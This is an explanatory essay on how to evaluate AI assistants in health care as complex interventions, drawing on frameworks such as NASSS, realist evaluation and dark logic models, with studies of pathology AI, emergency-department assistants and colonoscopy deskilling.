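Taken literally, the definition of a complex intervention covers almost anything people use at work, so it is more useful to ask how much people's behaviour and the setting could change a tool's effect. A few borderline tools, some without a language model, illustrate this.

A spelling checker's effect depends on behaviour, because typists can ignore it, but it would do much the same job in any office. It could cause serious harm by changing one drug's name to another's, but a test on a list of drug names would reveal this error.

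A dose calculator turns a child's weight into a dose. Testers can check its arithmetic thoroughly before anyone uses it, but how many overdoses the calculator prevents also depends on whether nurses weigh the child or guess, and whether a pharmacist already checks every prescription.

An alert that appears unasked, such as a warning that two drugs interact, may run on a single rule and be as simple as the dose calculator. It is still a more complex intervention, because its effect depends heavily on the setting. A doctor who sees three alerts a day will probably read them, while a doctor who sees sixty may click through them all, including the important one. Each new alert can therefore make the others less effective.

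If staff use a general chatbot without permission, the employer would see it as part of the context rather than an intervention, because the employer didn't introduce it. If the employer later tests an official assistant, the comparison group may already be using the unofficial one. The trial would then estimate the benefit of switching tools, which could be close to zero even if both tools help. Evaluators can also study the unofficial use itself, since the framework covers interventions that start in practice rather than with researchers.

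Most AI assistants are towards the complex end of this range, because somebody has to decide what to ask and whether to act on the answer. One that only translates appointment reminders would be closer to the spelling checker. Moore and colleagues also treat complexity as a continuum, and place on it even a brief conversation in which a doctor encourages a patient to use a weight-loss service. The title of Moore, Evans and colleagues' earlier editorial, *All interventions are complex, but some are more complex than others* (2017), sums up this position.

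Mark Petticrew, a public health researcher who later co-wrote the 2021 framework, made a more radical objection in a 2011 editorial. He argued that "simple" and "complex" describe the questions researchers choose to ask about an intervention, not the intervention itself. Researchers evaluating the message assistant could ask a simple question, such as how often its drafts contain a wrong dose, or a complex one, such as whether patients with chest pain get help sooner.

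If Petticrew is right, evaluators need to know what decision they are trying to make, and don't first have to settle whether AI assistants are complex interventions. A hospital choosing between two products with known error rates may only need to ask a simple question, while a health ministry planning a national rollout needs to ask more. This would also mean that a supplier can make any assistant look like a simple intervention by asking only simple questions about it.

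Petticrew's view works well as advice on choosing methods, but choosing a simple question doesn't ensure that the answer will hold elsewhere. Researchers can ask whether the iron fish reduces anaemia and get different answers in different regions because of the water or inherited blood conditions.

Even so, not every evaluation has to be elaborate. Moore and colleagues think that evaluating a whole system may be neither possible nor necessary, and that the systems perspective is mainly useful for identifying which uncertainties matter. In *Intervention complexity*, a chapter of the standard handbook for systematic reviews in health care, Thomas, Petticrew and colleagues (2024) warn that trying to account for complexity can make a review itself too complex and harder for readers to understand.

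### Function and form

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the same intervention. In its early guidance, the Medical Research Council told trial teams to standardise the content and delivery of an intervention as far as possible. Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004), in *Complex interventions*, suggested that standardising this way might be one reason large community programmes kept producing weak results. They proposed standardising an intervention's function, meaning the job it does in the process of change, and letting its form vary. For example, one town could teach family doctors a skill in a workshop while another taught the same skill differently. Both towns would be delivering the same intervention, so researchers could include them in one randomised trial.

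Some parts can still have a fixed form. *Exposing the key functions of a complex intervention for shared care* describes a mental health trial in which every site had the same core of trained facilitators, a toolkit and payments to practices. The practices and mental health teams then developed their own ways of discussing cases and recalling patients.

For the message assistant, the functions might be that patients get an answer to what they asked, that urgent messages reach a person quickly, and that a clinician judges every reply before it goes out. The model, the prompt (the supplier's standing instructions to the model) and the interface are form. The supplier can change all three, sometimes without telling the clinic, and a small change in form can remove a function:

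- A new button lets clinicians send ten drafts at once. The model and the prompt are the same, but clinicians may stop judging each reply.
- The supplier edits the prompt to make replies shorter. This is harmless unless the drafts no longer tell patients when to seek urgent help.
- The supplier switches to a more accurate model. There are fewer errors, but they are of a different kind, and clinicians keep looking for the old ones. The share of errors they catch could fall.

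A version number is therefore a poor guide to whether the intervention has changed, because replacing the whole model may preserve every function and adding a button may change one. The clinic would have to check the functions directly, for example by timing how long clinicians spend on each draft, or by planting a few faulty drafts in a supervised exercise to see which clinicians notice the faults.

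In Hawe and colleagues' examples, local people adapt a programme to suit their own town, guided by a theory of how it works. A supplier's update to an AI assistant, by contrast, may reach every clinic at once and may be meant to cut costs. Skivington and colleagues ask for transparent reporting whenever an intervention changes, but this is only possible if the supplier tells the clinic about the change. Researchers can design trials to allow for updates, but they need that information too.

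How broadly the clinic words each function also affects which updates count as changing the intervention. Almost no update would count if the function were "helping clinicians with messages", whereas every update would create a new intervention, and make the old evidence inapplicable, if the function specified the exact length and layout of each draft. Hawe and colleagues warned that talk of complex systems should not become an excuse for "anything goes". A reasonable safeguard is for the clinic to write down, before the first update, what staff would have to observe to conclude that a function had failed.

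### Judging complexity domain by domain

In *Beyond Adoption*, Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) followed clinics in one British hospital trust that offered patients video appointments over Skype. The diabetes service for young adults and the cancer surgery service eventually held about 20% of their follow-up appointments this way. The service for pregnant women with diabetes gave up on them. Its patients had a high-risk condition, usually saw several clinicians in different departments, and kept their own paper notes at home, which the clinician couldn't see during a call.

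The video clinics were part of one of six case studies, in which the team followed technology programmes for up to three years across more than 20 organisations. They built the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) from these studies and a review of 28 earlier frameworks. It has seven domains, each with one or more questions answered as simple, complicated or complex. Programmes that were only complicated were difficult but possible to introduce. Those with complexity in several domains rarely, if ever, became part of normal services.

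Here is how the imagined message assistant might come out, taking the hardest answer in each domain:

| Domain | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Complex | Messages may be about anything from a sore toe to chest pain |
| Technology | Complicated | It has to connect to the patient record, and staff need training |
| Value | Complicated | The supplier has a clear business case, but nobody knows the benefit to patients |
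| Adopters | Complicated | Clinicians must learn to check drafts instead of writing replies |
| Organisation | Complicated | The clinic can decide alone, but needs a new routine for sorting messages |
| Wider context | Complicated | Regulators are still working out who is liable for a bad reply |
| Adaptation over time | Complex | The supplier controls updates, and the clinic can't adjust the product itself |

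The table is most useful for finding ways to simplify the project. If the clinic limited the assistant to questions about appointments and opening hours, the condition domain would become simple. A contract that gave the clinic notice of updates and the right to refuse them would make adaptation easier. A spelling checker, by comparison, would be simple in nearly every row.

Greenhalgh and colleagues did not intend NASSS as a checklist, and they do not think it can support firm predictions about which domain will prove decisive. They developed it entirely in the UK, from programmes they were also following closely. Knowing how each programme was going could have influenced how complex it seemed to them.

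Another limitation of NASSS is that it is mainly about whether a technology will last and spread. This matters more for AI assistants than for the technologies in the case studies. Greenhalgh and Abimbola's *The NASSS Framework* states as a general rule that the more complexity there is, the less likely sustained adoption is. But a chatbot that staff open in a browser needs no budget, training or board decision. It could spread through a hospital in weeks while its effects on care remained as hard to predict as those of any complex programme. Evaluators therefore can't count on complexity to slow the adoption of such a tool while they study its effects.

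### A proposal to extend the framework for AI

Loy and Bantry-White, of University College Cork, consider whether the Medical Research Council framework is adequate for AI in social services. In *Evaluating AI in Social Programs* (Loy and Bantry-White, 2026), they call it promising but say that it neglects the socio-technical nature of AI systems, meaning the way that people and technology shape each other, and the systems' dynamic and emergent properties. They would add six dimensions:

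1. Anticipatory design, to identify uncertain impacts early and reduce the harm.
2. Ethical considerations, especially transparency, accountability and equity.
3. Continuous impact evaluation, to detect emergent and unintended effects.
4. Participatory design, so that the people affected help to shape the system.
5. Attention to how automation changes professional roles and practices.
6. A broader view of adherence that includes adaptation, resistance and differences between settings.

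They also propose calling professional practice that uses AI a "socio-technical intervention". The proposal is conceptual, and they leave turning it into a usable method to future research.

Some of it is already in the 2021 framework. Participatory design overlaps heavily with engaging stakeholders, and emergence is one of the four system properties. Ethics is new to the list of core elements, though any decent research ethics committee would raise some of the same issues. The sixth dimension may be the most useful for AI assistants. In a drug trial, adherence usually means that patients take the pill, and more adherence is usually better. A clinician who rejects a dangerous draft isn't following the assistant but is doing what the programme theory requires. If clinicians send 95% of drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent or the clinicians may have stopped reading them. An evaluator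 can't tell which from the figure alone, and has to learn how the clinicians decided.

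## Realist evaluation: explaining effects by context and mechanism

The main aim of realist evaluation is to learn how people decide. Two British sociologists, Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, set out the approach in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation* summarises their argument that asking only whether a programme works is of little use to the people who have to make decisions about it.

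Realist evaluation starts from a "generative" view of causation. *Methods in realist evaluation* (Renmans and Pleguezuelo, 2023) describes this as the view that interventions lead to specific outcomes in specific contexts because they trigger underlying mechanisms. The more familiar view is that sparks cause explosions if explosions regularly follow sparks and are rarer without them. A randomised trial suits this second view because it compares what happens to people with and without an intervention.

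Pawson and Tilley use gunpowder as an example. A spark sets it off because of its chemical composition, but not if the powder is damp. An evaluator who tested sparks only in damp warehouses would conclude that they have no effect, while one who pooled results from damp and dry warehouses would find a moderate effect. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would be much help in predicting whether a spark would set off the powder in a particular warehouse.

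Realist evaluators still need to know which outcomes follow an intervention, because a mechanism without an outcome explains nothing. Some run realist randomised trials, though others dispute whether realist evaluation and randomised trials are compatible.

### Cameras in car parks

Tilley had already tried out these ideas for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Tilley (1993), in *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, looked at security cameras in the car parks of six English towns, cities and boroughs. A camera can't physically stop anyone from stealing a car, so he listed nine mechanisms that might explain a fall in theft, including these:

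- The police catch thieves on camera and take them off the streets.
- Potential thieves stay away because they are afraid of being caught.
- Drivers feel safer and use the car park more, and thieves don't like having so many people around.
- Camera operators send guards to the right place at the right time.
- Signs about the cameras remind drivers to lock their cars and hide their valuables.

Each mechanism works only under certain conditions. If commuters already fill a car park by half past eight every morning, more drivers can't start using it. Operators can't send guards at an isolated site if there are none there. Catching thieves works best if there are few of them, and you can't tell how many there are from the number of thefts, since one person or a thousand could commit a thousand thefts a year.

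Tilley then used local facts to rule out mechanisms. In Lewisham, in south London, the recordings were too poor to identify anybody, and the cameras had led to no arrests after eighteen months. Recorded car crimes still fell from 24 in one spring and early summer to 6 in the same period the next year. If the fall was real, catching thieves can't have caused it. Thieves' fear of the cameras or drivers' greater care are likelier explanations.

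In Hull, thefts of cars from one car park fell from 27 to 3, while in the city centre as a whole they fell by only 6%. Daytime use of the car park rose by about 9%, which Tilley thought too little to explain the drop. In Bradford there were again no arrests, and no guards close by. But the car park had acquired better lighting and freshly painted walls along with its cameras, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the cameras.

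These numbers are small, and a trial statistician would want much better comparisons, but ruling out a mechanism can take less data than measuring an effect. Here, knowing reliably that nobody was arrested is enough to show that arrests did not cause the effect.

In Hartlepool, car parks with cameras did better than those without, but the advantage began to fade within about a year. Tilley had expected this where thieves feared being caught but ran no real risk of it. His explanation does not fit Hartlepool very well, because the town had constant monitoring, guards and a few well-publicised convictions.

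### Context, mechanism and outcome

In Pawson and Tilley's later work, a mechanism consists of the resources an intervention offers and how people reason in response. The camera and its warning sign are resources, and the thief's belief that somebody is watching is the reasoning. One of the nine car-park mechanisms, imprisoning thieves, fits this definition badly because it reduces theft whatever the thieves think about cameras.

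*Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention* (Shaw, Steele Gray and colleagues, 2018) stresses that a mechanism is an account of how activities change behaviour, so "holding team meetings" or "installing an assistant" is not a mechanism. Context can include people's abilities, their relationships, their organisation's rules and the wider economy. The outcome is what results from people's responses.

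A context-mechanism-outcome configuration combines the three in a testable statement. For the imagined message assistant, one configuration might be that when clinicians have protected time for messages (context), a draft that shows which part of the record it relies on leads them to check that part before sending (mechanism), so fewer wrong replies reach patients (outcome). Without protected time, clinicians may send the same draft without reading it.

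### A realist study of AI in pathology

Louart, Baldé and colleagues (2023), in *Realist Evaluation*, divide the method into four stages. Evaluators reconstruct the theory behind an intervention, turn it into propositions about contexts, mechanisms and outcomes, test these against data, and then refine them into a more general theory. A team based mainly in Leeds applied this method to AI tools for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue on slides. These tools analyse images and are not language-model assistants, but they raise a similar question about when a specialist will rely on software.

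To develop their first theory, King, Wright and colleagues (2023) searched the literature and kept 101 of 1,433 documents, as they report in *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They selected documents for relevance rather than rigour because at this stage they were collecting people's ideas about how AI would help. They also searched specifically for the writings of Eric Topol, a cardiologist known for his optimistic book on medical AI.

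The documents included a lot about benefits but very little about how pathologists would reason, so the team filled the gap with existing theories. According to one of these, normalization process theory, staff are more likely to make a tool part of their routine if they understand how it differs from what they did before, help introduce it, adapt their work to it and can judge its benefits.

The team produced four configurations, one for each job that AI might do. The main difference in context was between large specialist centres and small general departments. Specialists can ask each other about a difficult slide, so the team reasoned that AI would improve their accuracy only a little and would mostly help by reducing their workload.

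In *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, published a few months before the review, King, Williams and colleagues (2022) then tested the theory by interviewing 20 consultants and 5 trainees from five NHS organisations in the north of England. Nine of the consultants were generalists and eleven were specialists, which mattered because the theory predicted different benefits for each.

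The interviewer used a method called the teacher–learner cycle, in which the researcher explains the theory and the respondent corrects it from experience. Most interviewers try to hide what they expect to hear. Realists show it openly, because a pathologist can't say where a theory goes wrong without knowing what it is. The obvious danger is that respondents will politely agree. In this case they often didn't:

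| AI's job | First configuration | What interviewees said | Refined configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and measuring | Pathologists trust the output, so accuracy and efficiency improve | Trust was not a concern for such simple tasks | Much the same, but pathologists also need to see a benefit for patients |
| Marking suspicious areas | Pathologists look at less of each slide and save time | Colleagues might neglect the unmarked areas | The AI checks after the pathologist, which improves accuracy in fields such as prostate |
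| Giving a second opinion | Small general departments become more accurate | Generalists use many different grading rules and would like help with them | The AI supports grading in those departments |
| Screening out negative cases | Specialist teams have less work | Pathologists would recheck any case reported under their own name | Workload falls in national screening programmes, if the rules on liability are clear |

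In the biggest change, the team dropped explanations as a requirement and required rigorous evaluation instead. From the literature, they had expected pathologists to want AI that could explain its conclusions. The interviewer asked about this indirectly, by raising the "black box" nature of AI, and most interviewees did not mind it as long as somebody had evaluated the tool properly. Several, including one who said "We work in a complete black box", pointed out that experienced pathologists can't always explain their own conclusions either.

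The answers about liability are probably the most useful for people who evaluate AI assistants. One pathologist compared relying on a screening tool to signing a trainee's report without looking at the case. A tool could therefore be extremely accurate and still save no time, because a careful professional repeats the work before signing.

None of the interviewees had used AI, however, so their answers are evidence of what pathologists expect to do. People do not always predict their own actions well. Louart and colleagues also insist that evaluators need outcome data to develop configurations, and the Leeds team had none. King and colleagues treat their configurations as theories for others to test when AI arrives in pathology departments.

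Even this much required transcribing and analysing about 23 hours of recorded interviews. Louart and colleagues warn that realist evaluation is slow and difficult to master, and that funders who expect a single measure of impact may not know how to use the results.

### Taking a theory to a new site

A hospital in another country can't assume it will get the same results as a hospital in Leeds, but it can use the theory that explains them. Realist evaluators aim for what the sociologist Robert Merton called a middle-range theory, which is general enough to apply to similar programmes and specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim "Pathologists in Leeds recheck slides" is too narrow. The claim "Professionals recheck whatever they have to sign" could also apply to radiologists, or to doctors who sign notes drafted by an ambient scribe.

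At the new site, evaluators would find out who signs the work and who is liable for mistakes, predict how much rechecking there will be, and then measure it. If doctors there sign everything without looking, the theory needs another condition, perhaps that people stop rechecking when they have too much to sign.

Theories about cameras have spread in this way too. Gill and Turbin applied Pawson and Tilley's approach to cameras in two shops. *Considering local context when evaluating a closed circuit television system* notes that cameras have worked in car parks but have had mixed success in city centres, public housing and public transport. A possible reason is that fear of being recorded deters people planning to steal a car more than people who start drunken fights.

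### A medication-safety tool that people already used

Jeffries, Phipps and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the implementation and adoption of a technological intervention*, applied realist evaluation to Eclipse Live, software already in use that searches patients' records for people whose medicines might harm them. All the general practices in one area of southern England and the local NHS body that oversaw their prescribing had signed up to it. In 2014, the researchers ran five interviews and four focus groups, and spent two hours watching one pharmacist use the software.

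They started with configurations from the literature and from informal talks with users, and revised them as the study went on. Three of the results give an idea of the evidence behind them:

- When the central team searched for risky prescriptions, the software led to "efficient use of time" and allowed comparisons between practices. The support for this came from a GP who led on prescribing for the area and said that a search which used to take three or four weeks now took 90 minutes.
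- When GPs monitored individual patients, it "focuses attention on medications", so that those most in need got a review. The same GP described how easily a doctor can watch a patient's kidney function decline and forget to review the drugs that depend on it.
- In practices where staff didn't log in, patients might wait longer for a review. Another GP said that a printed alert "sits in my in tray with 500 other items of equal urgency", sometimes for months.

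Jeffries and colleagues call not logging in a "blocking mechanism", meaning a response that stops the intervention from having its effect. This addition is helpful because evaluators of AI assistants also need to explain why an assistant had no effect. Some cases are simpler, though. Local pharmacists thought the software would help them but never got access to it, so they had no resource to respond to.

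The evidence is thin. Only 18 people took part, and the GP focus group consisted only of the two GPs above, one enthusiastic and one not. Another 14 people declined, mostly because they lacked time or didn't use the software. They could have said most about why the software went unused. Jeffries and colleagues had no direct measure of safety, so the study can't show whether the tool prevented any harm.

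### Two assistants that clinicians set aside

Two evaluations from 2026 have good records of what clinicians did but less evidence of why. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study, published in *Nature Medicine*, of the SHAKED assistant in a busy emergency department. One of two parallel units had the assistant. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

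Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, each extra hour of work cut the odds of a doctor opening it by 28%. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight.

The other assistant summarises patients' records inside software made by Epic, a large American supplier. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, the trial's registration, describes a 90-day trial that randomly assigned 284 outpatient physicians to the summaries or usual care. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that clinicians interacted with 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. The tool saved them 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Yet their task load fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale, and their burnout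 scores improved slightly.

Yesil attributes the decline in the emergency department to fatigue. This could explain why use fell during shifts, but it doesn't explain so easily why use also fell over the four weeks. Yesil Science blames a lack of trust for the decline at UCLA. Several other configurations would also fit the published totals:

| Assistant | Possible configuration | What the records should show if it is right |
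|---|---|---|
| SHAKED | Late in a shift, tired doctors decide that opening another program is too much effort | Use falls with hours worked, even on quiet days and for similar patients |
| SHAKED | When many patients are waiting, doctors feel they can't spare the time | Use depends on the queue and not on the hour of the shift |
| SHAKED | Late in a shift, doctors are mostly finishing with patients whose treatment they have already planned | Use stays level for newly arrived patients |
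| SHAKED | After a few weeks, doctors can guess its advice on common problems | Use falls from week to week for common problems but not for rare ones |
| Epic summaries | Clinicians who find mistakes feel they have to read the whole record anyway | Clinicians stop soon after they find a mistake |
| Epic summaries | Clinicians know most of their patients and only want a summary for the others | Use stays high for new patients with long records |
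| Epic summaries | Clinicians are pleased that somebody is trying to help, and rate their work as lighter | Ratings improve as much among those who rarely open a summary |

Some evidence supports several of these. At UCLA, 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries and mentioned omissions 46 times but hallucinations only 5 times. Omissions are particularly bad for trust because a reader can't find them without going through the record.

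It is also plausible that clinicians use assistants selectively. The odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, and *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* cites earlier work showing that clinicians are generally good at recognising problems at the limits of their expertise. If they open an assistant mainly for those problems, low use may be desirable for a hospital.

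The hospital's next step should therefore depend on why use fell. If doctors are tired, the supplier could put the advice on a screen they already have open. If they don't trust the summaries, the supplier needs to fix the omissions. If the summaries help with a few difficult patients and doctors sensibly ignore the rest, there may be nothing to fix. Falling use alone doesn't support Yesil Science's conclusion that "the implementation is broken".

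### Is the line between context and mechanism arbitrary?

Shaw and colleagues had trouble separating context from mechanism when they studied community health care in Canada and New Zealand. Evaluators normally treat a government policy as context, but in one of the cases studied, a policy worked more like a mechanism, early in a chain of events that led to good outcomes for patients. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the distinction may be arbitrary, because a mechanism early in the chain becomes part of the context for whatever comes later.

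The insurers' payment rule in the ambient scribe example has the same ambiguity. It is context for somebody studying how doctors use the scribe, but it might be the mechanism for somebody studying how insurers influence medicine. *Social mechanisms* similarly says that researchers explaining large social changes look for mechanisms in institutions, while those who want to know whether a fitness programme makes people healthier look at how the participants reason.

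Shaw and colleagues don't think this is a reason to give up on realist research, though they want researchers to justify how they separate context from mechanism. A hospital manager needs to know whether the configuration correctly predicts that bills will rise where the payment rule applies and not elsewhere, and for that it hardly matters which column of a table contains the rule.

Their other question, whether reasoning has to be conscious, is more of a practical problem. They give the example of an experienced driver who stops at a stop sign without thinking. A clinician may approve an assistant's drafts much the same way, but would probably describe a more careful process in an interview. Evaluators who suspect this need observation or software logs as well as interviews.

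### What would refute a configuration

Each added contextual condition also increases the number of possible configurations. The refined version for counting and measuring in pathology lists five conditions, including adequate computers and support from national bodies. If each can be present or absent, there are 32 combinations, more than any evaluator could test, and the team had access to five NHS organisations. Evaluators can reasonably concentrate on conditions that differ between sites that might adopt the tool, and on those where rival explanations predict different results. They should label the remaining conditions as assumptions.

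A more serious worry is that researchers who refine a theory after seeing the data can make it fit anything. Suppose an assistant helps at two clinics out of five, and an evaluator records 20 yes-or-no facts about each clinic, all of them as irrelevant as coin tosses. Any one fact has a 1 in 16 chance of separating the two successes perfectly from the three failures:

- Chance that at least one of the 20 facts does so: 1 − (15/16)^20 = 0.72

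An evaluator will probably find some feature of the context that fits all the results, and can then think of a mechanism to go with it. But predictions based on an irrelevant fact would be right at all of five new clinics only once in 32 attempts, so evaluators should write down their refined configurations before they collect data at the next site. Interviews also help somewhat, because staff can reject a mechanism they don't recognise.

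A configuration fails at a site if any of these turns out to be true:

- The context is right and people have the resource, but they don't reason in the way the configuration states.
- They do reason that way, but the outcome doesn't follow.
- The outcome is just as common in places without the context, so the context isn't needed.

Realists believe that a mechanism can exist without producing a visible effect. Louart and colleagues note that several mechanisms can also act at once and push the outcome in opposite directions. When an expected effect does not appear, a defender of the proposed mechanism can therefore always suggest that something else prevented it. That may well be true, but the defender should have to name the obstacle and show that it was there.

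For example, SHAKED's logs might show that on quiet days doctors open the assistant as often in their eighth hour as in their first. This would count against the fatigue configuration. Its supporters could reasonably reply that quiet days are less tiring, but they would then have to measure how tired the doctors were instead of how long they had worked.

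## Unintended effects and how to look for them in advance

The fall in doctors' use of SHAKED was easy to spot because the software logged usage. Many effects of an assistant leave no such record, and evaluators will probably miss them unless they plan in advance to look for them.

It helps to separate four problems that people often discuss together as "risks of AI". Suppose a clinic's doctors use an assistant that suggests diagnoses and treatments:

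- A fault in the output. The assistant gives a dose for a child that is ten times too high. A pharmacist grading its answers will see the error without knowing anything about the clinic.
- Misuse. A doctor gets the assistant to write to an insurer about symptoms the patient doesn't have. The letter is clear and medically sound, and a grader who has never met the patient can't tell it from an honest one.
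- A harmful effect of correct output. The assistant accurately lists six rare causes of a headache. The doctor orders scans to rule them out, and one shows a harmless lump that leads to unnecessary surgery. Higher bills from accurate notes are the same kind of problem.
- An effect on people who never use the tool. The doctors refer more patients to the local hospital, each for a good reason, and patients from another clinic wait longer. Nothing in the assistant's answers mentions those patients.

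Testers can check for some kinds of misuse by making openly dishonest requests and seeing whether the assistant refuses. They still won't learn how many doctors would make such requests at work, or how many would leave out the part that reveals the dishonesty.

### From Merton to hospital computers

*Evaluating unintended consequences* also counts effects on groups the planners never had in mind as unintended. It traces the idea of unintended consequences to a 1936 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, who called them "unanticipated", which is slightly different. A hospital can foresee that new software will annoy its nurses and buy it anyway. The annoyance is then unintended but anticipated. Better forecasting only helps with effects that nobody anticipated.

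Hospitals saw unintended effects in the 2000s, when many replaced handwritten prescriptions with order-entry systems, in which doctors pick drugs and tests on a screen. In 2005, Ross Koppel and colleagues described 22 ways one American hospital's system made medication errors more likely. For example, the screen listed the dose sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors assumed these were the recommended doses. The list was accurate, so checking it against the pharmacy's stock would not have revealed the problem. A year later, Emily Campbell and colleagues sorted the unintended consequences of such systems into nine types, of which extra work for clinicians was the most common.

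Both teams were studying systems that hospitals already depended on. It would obviously be better to have such a list before installing anything.

### How to build a dark logic model

A logic model is a diagram of how a programme should work, from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. *'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way to draw up a dark logic model, a similar diagram of how the programme could do harm.

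Bonell had led the evaluation of the Young People's Development Programme, which gave at-risk teenagers in England mentoring, sports, arts and extra lessons. It aimed to reduce pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. The evaluators followed 1,637 young people at 27 programme sites and 1,087 at 27 similar sites without the programme. Girls in the programme had nearly four times as many pregnancies as girls at the comparison sites, and more than twice as many programme participants played truant. The study wasn't randomised and the evaluators lost touch with many participants, but the differences were so large that they judged the programme ineffective at best and probably harmful. They could suggest reasons afterwards, but they hadn't collected the data to test them.

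To build a dark logic model, evaluators first draw the ordinary one and question its assumptions. Bonell and colleagues then suggest three sources of ideas about harm, and show what each could have contributed to the youth programme's evaluation:

1. How people might respond to the rules and resources around them. The government set the sites targets for recruiting and keeping participants. Evaluators could have predicted that staff would look for a captive audience, such as pupils whose schools made them attend instead of going to lessons. Those pupils might then have come to see themselves as troublemakers.
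2. Earlier programmes, ideally some that worked and some that did harm. A successful American programme did not select teenagers for their risky behaviour. Some harmful programmes did.
3. People who know the setting. Local managers could have told the evaluators that staff were extremely anxious about the recruitment targets, and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to fund their existing work.

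Evaluators then use the model to decide what to measure. If this one had included the captive audience, they could have recorded how many participants at each site attended because their school required it, and checked whether sites with more of these participants had worse results.

Bonell and colleagues distinguish "paradoxical effects", where a programme worsens the outcome it was meant to improve, from "harmful externalities", where it damages something else. The pregnancies were a paradoxical effect, and the evaluators found them because they were measuring pregnancy anyway. They could easily have missed an externality, and most evaluators seem to run this risk. Of 43 study protocols from a major British funder of public health research, 14 didn't mention harm and another 17 covered only paradoxical effects. Only one included a plan to investigate how any harm came about.

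Other researchers have since used the method for different programmes. The team in *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a trial of a scheme for alcohol health champions, used the three sources above to work through a table of five categories of harm. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* uses a dark logic model to identify research questions about treating patients at home. For digital tools, *Using Digital Technology for Sexual and Reproductive Health* recommends asking potential users how they share their devices and whether they could keep messages private. Testing the messages themselves would not reveal privacy problems such as a husband reading a patient's phone.

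Evaluators of AI assistants should probably define harm more broadly than Bonell and colleagues, who count only harm to people receiving the intervention and exclude very rare effects. Taken literally, their definition leaves out the patients from the other clinic who wait longer for the hospital.

### A model for a clinical advice assistant

In the ordinary logic model for the clinic's assistant, a doctor describes a case, the assistant suggests a diagnosis and treatment, the doctor corrects any mistakes, and the patient gets better care. This could go wrong in at least three ways:

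| Harm | How it could happen | Source of the idea | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Doctors ask the assistant before thinking a case through, get less practice, and do worse without it | Studies of similar tools | The same doctors get fewer cases right on days without the assistant |
| Reliance on wrong advice | Visits get quicker, managers book more patients, and doctors no longer have time to check the advice | Thinking through targets and workload | Doctors follow wrong advice almost as often as right advice |
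| Attention drawn from what the tool doesn't cover | The assistant asks only about symptoms and drugs, doctors spend the visit answering it, and nobody asks whether the patient is safe at home | Conversations with staff | Doctors record fewer checks that the assistant never prompts |

How often doctors follow the advice can be a misleading measure of reliance. Suppose that in the first month they follow 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, and six months later they follow 85% and 50%. If 95% of the advice is right, the overall share they follow rises from 67.5% to about 83%, which the supplier could present as growing trust. But the gap between the rates at which they follow right and wrong advice has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 35. To measure this gap, the clinic needs an experienced doctor to review a sample of cases and decide which advice was wrong.

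Staff can often say where their attention goes. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* quotes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, who finds it hard to focus on her work because of alerts "that may or may not mean something". A clinic that heard this from its own nurses could choose one or two routine checks that the assistant doesn't cover, such as examining diabetic patients' feet, and count how often staff do them before and after the assistant is introduced.

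Loss of skill takes the most planning, since the clinic has to keep some cases unassisted. It also needs enough of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of cases in each period is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290 cases before the assistant arrives and 290 after. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires about 1,090 in each period, and a clinic with ten unassisted cases a day would need more than five months to collect the second set. The clinic would have to look only for a large loss of skill or pool its cases with other clinics.

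### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software is an image detector rather than an AI assistant, but it also leaves the decision to the doctor. Researchers have measured how doctors who use it perform when they work without it.

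*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after the software arrived, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures while people got used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

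| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds ratio, adjusted mainly for patients' age and sex, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

A trial that compared days with and without the software would use only the last two rows, and would show detection 2.9 points higher with the software. But across all 1,382 patients seen after the software arrived, the detection rate was 24.0%, 4.4 points lower than before. If exposure to the software caused the fall, it also lowered the rate in the trial's control group, and at least some of the apparent benefit came from doctors doing worse without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has happened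 in other trials.

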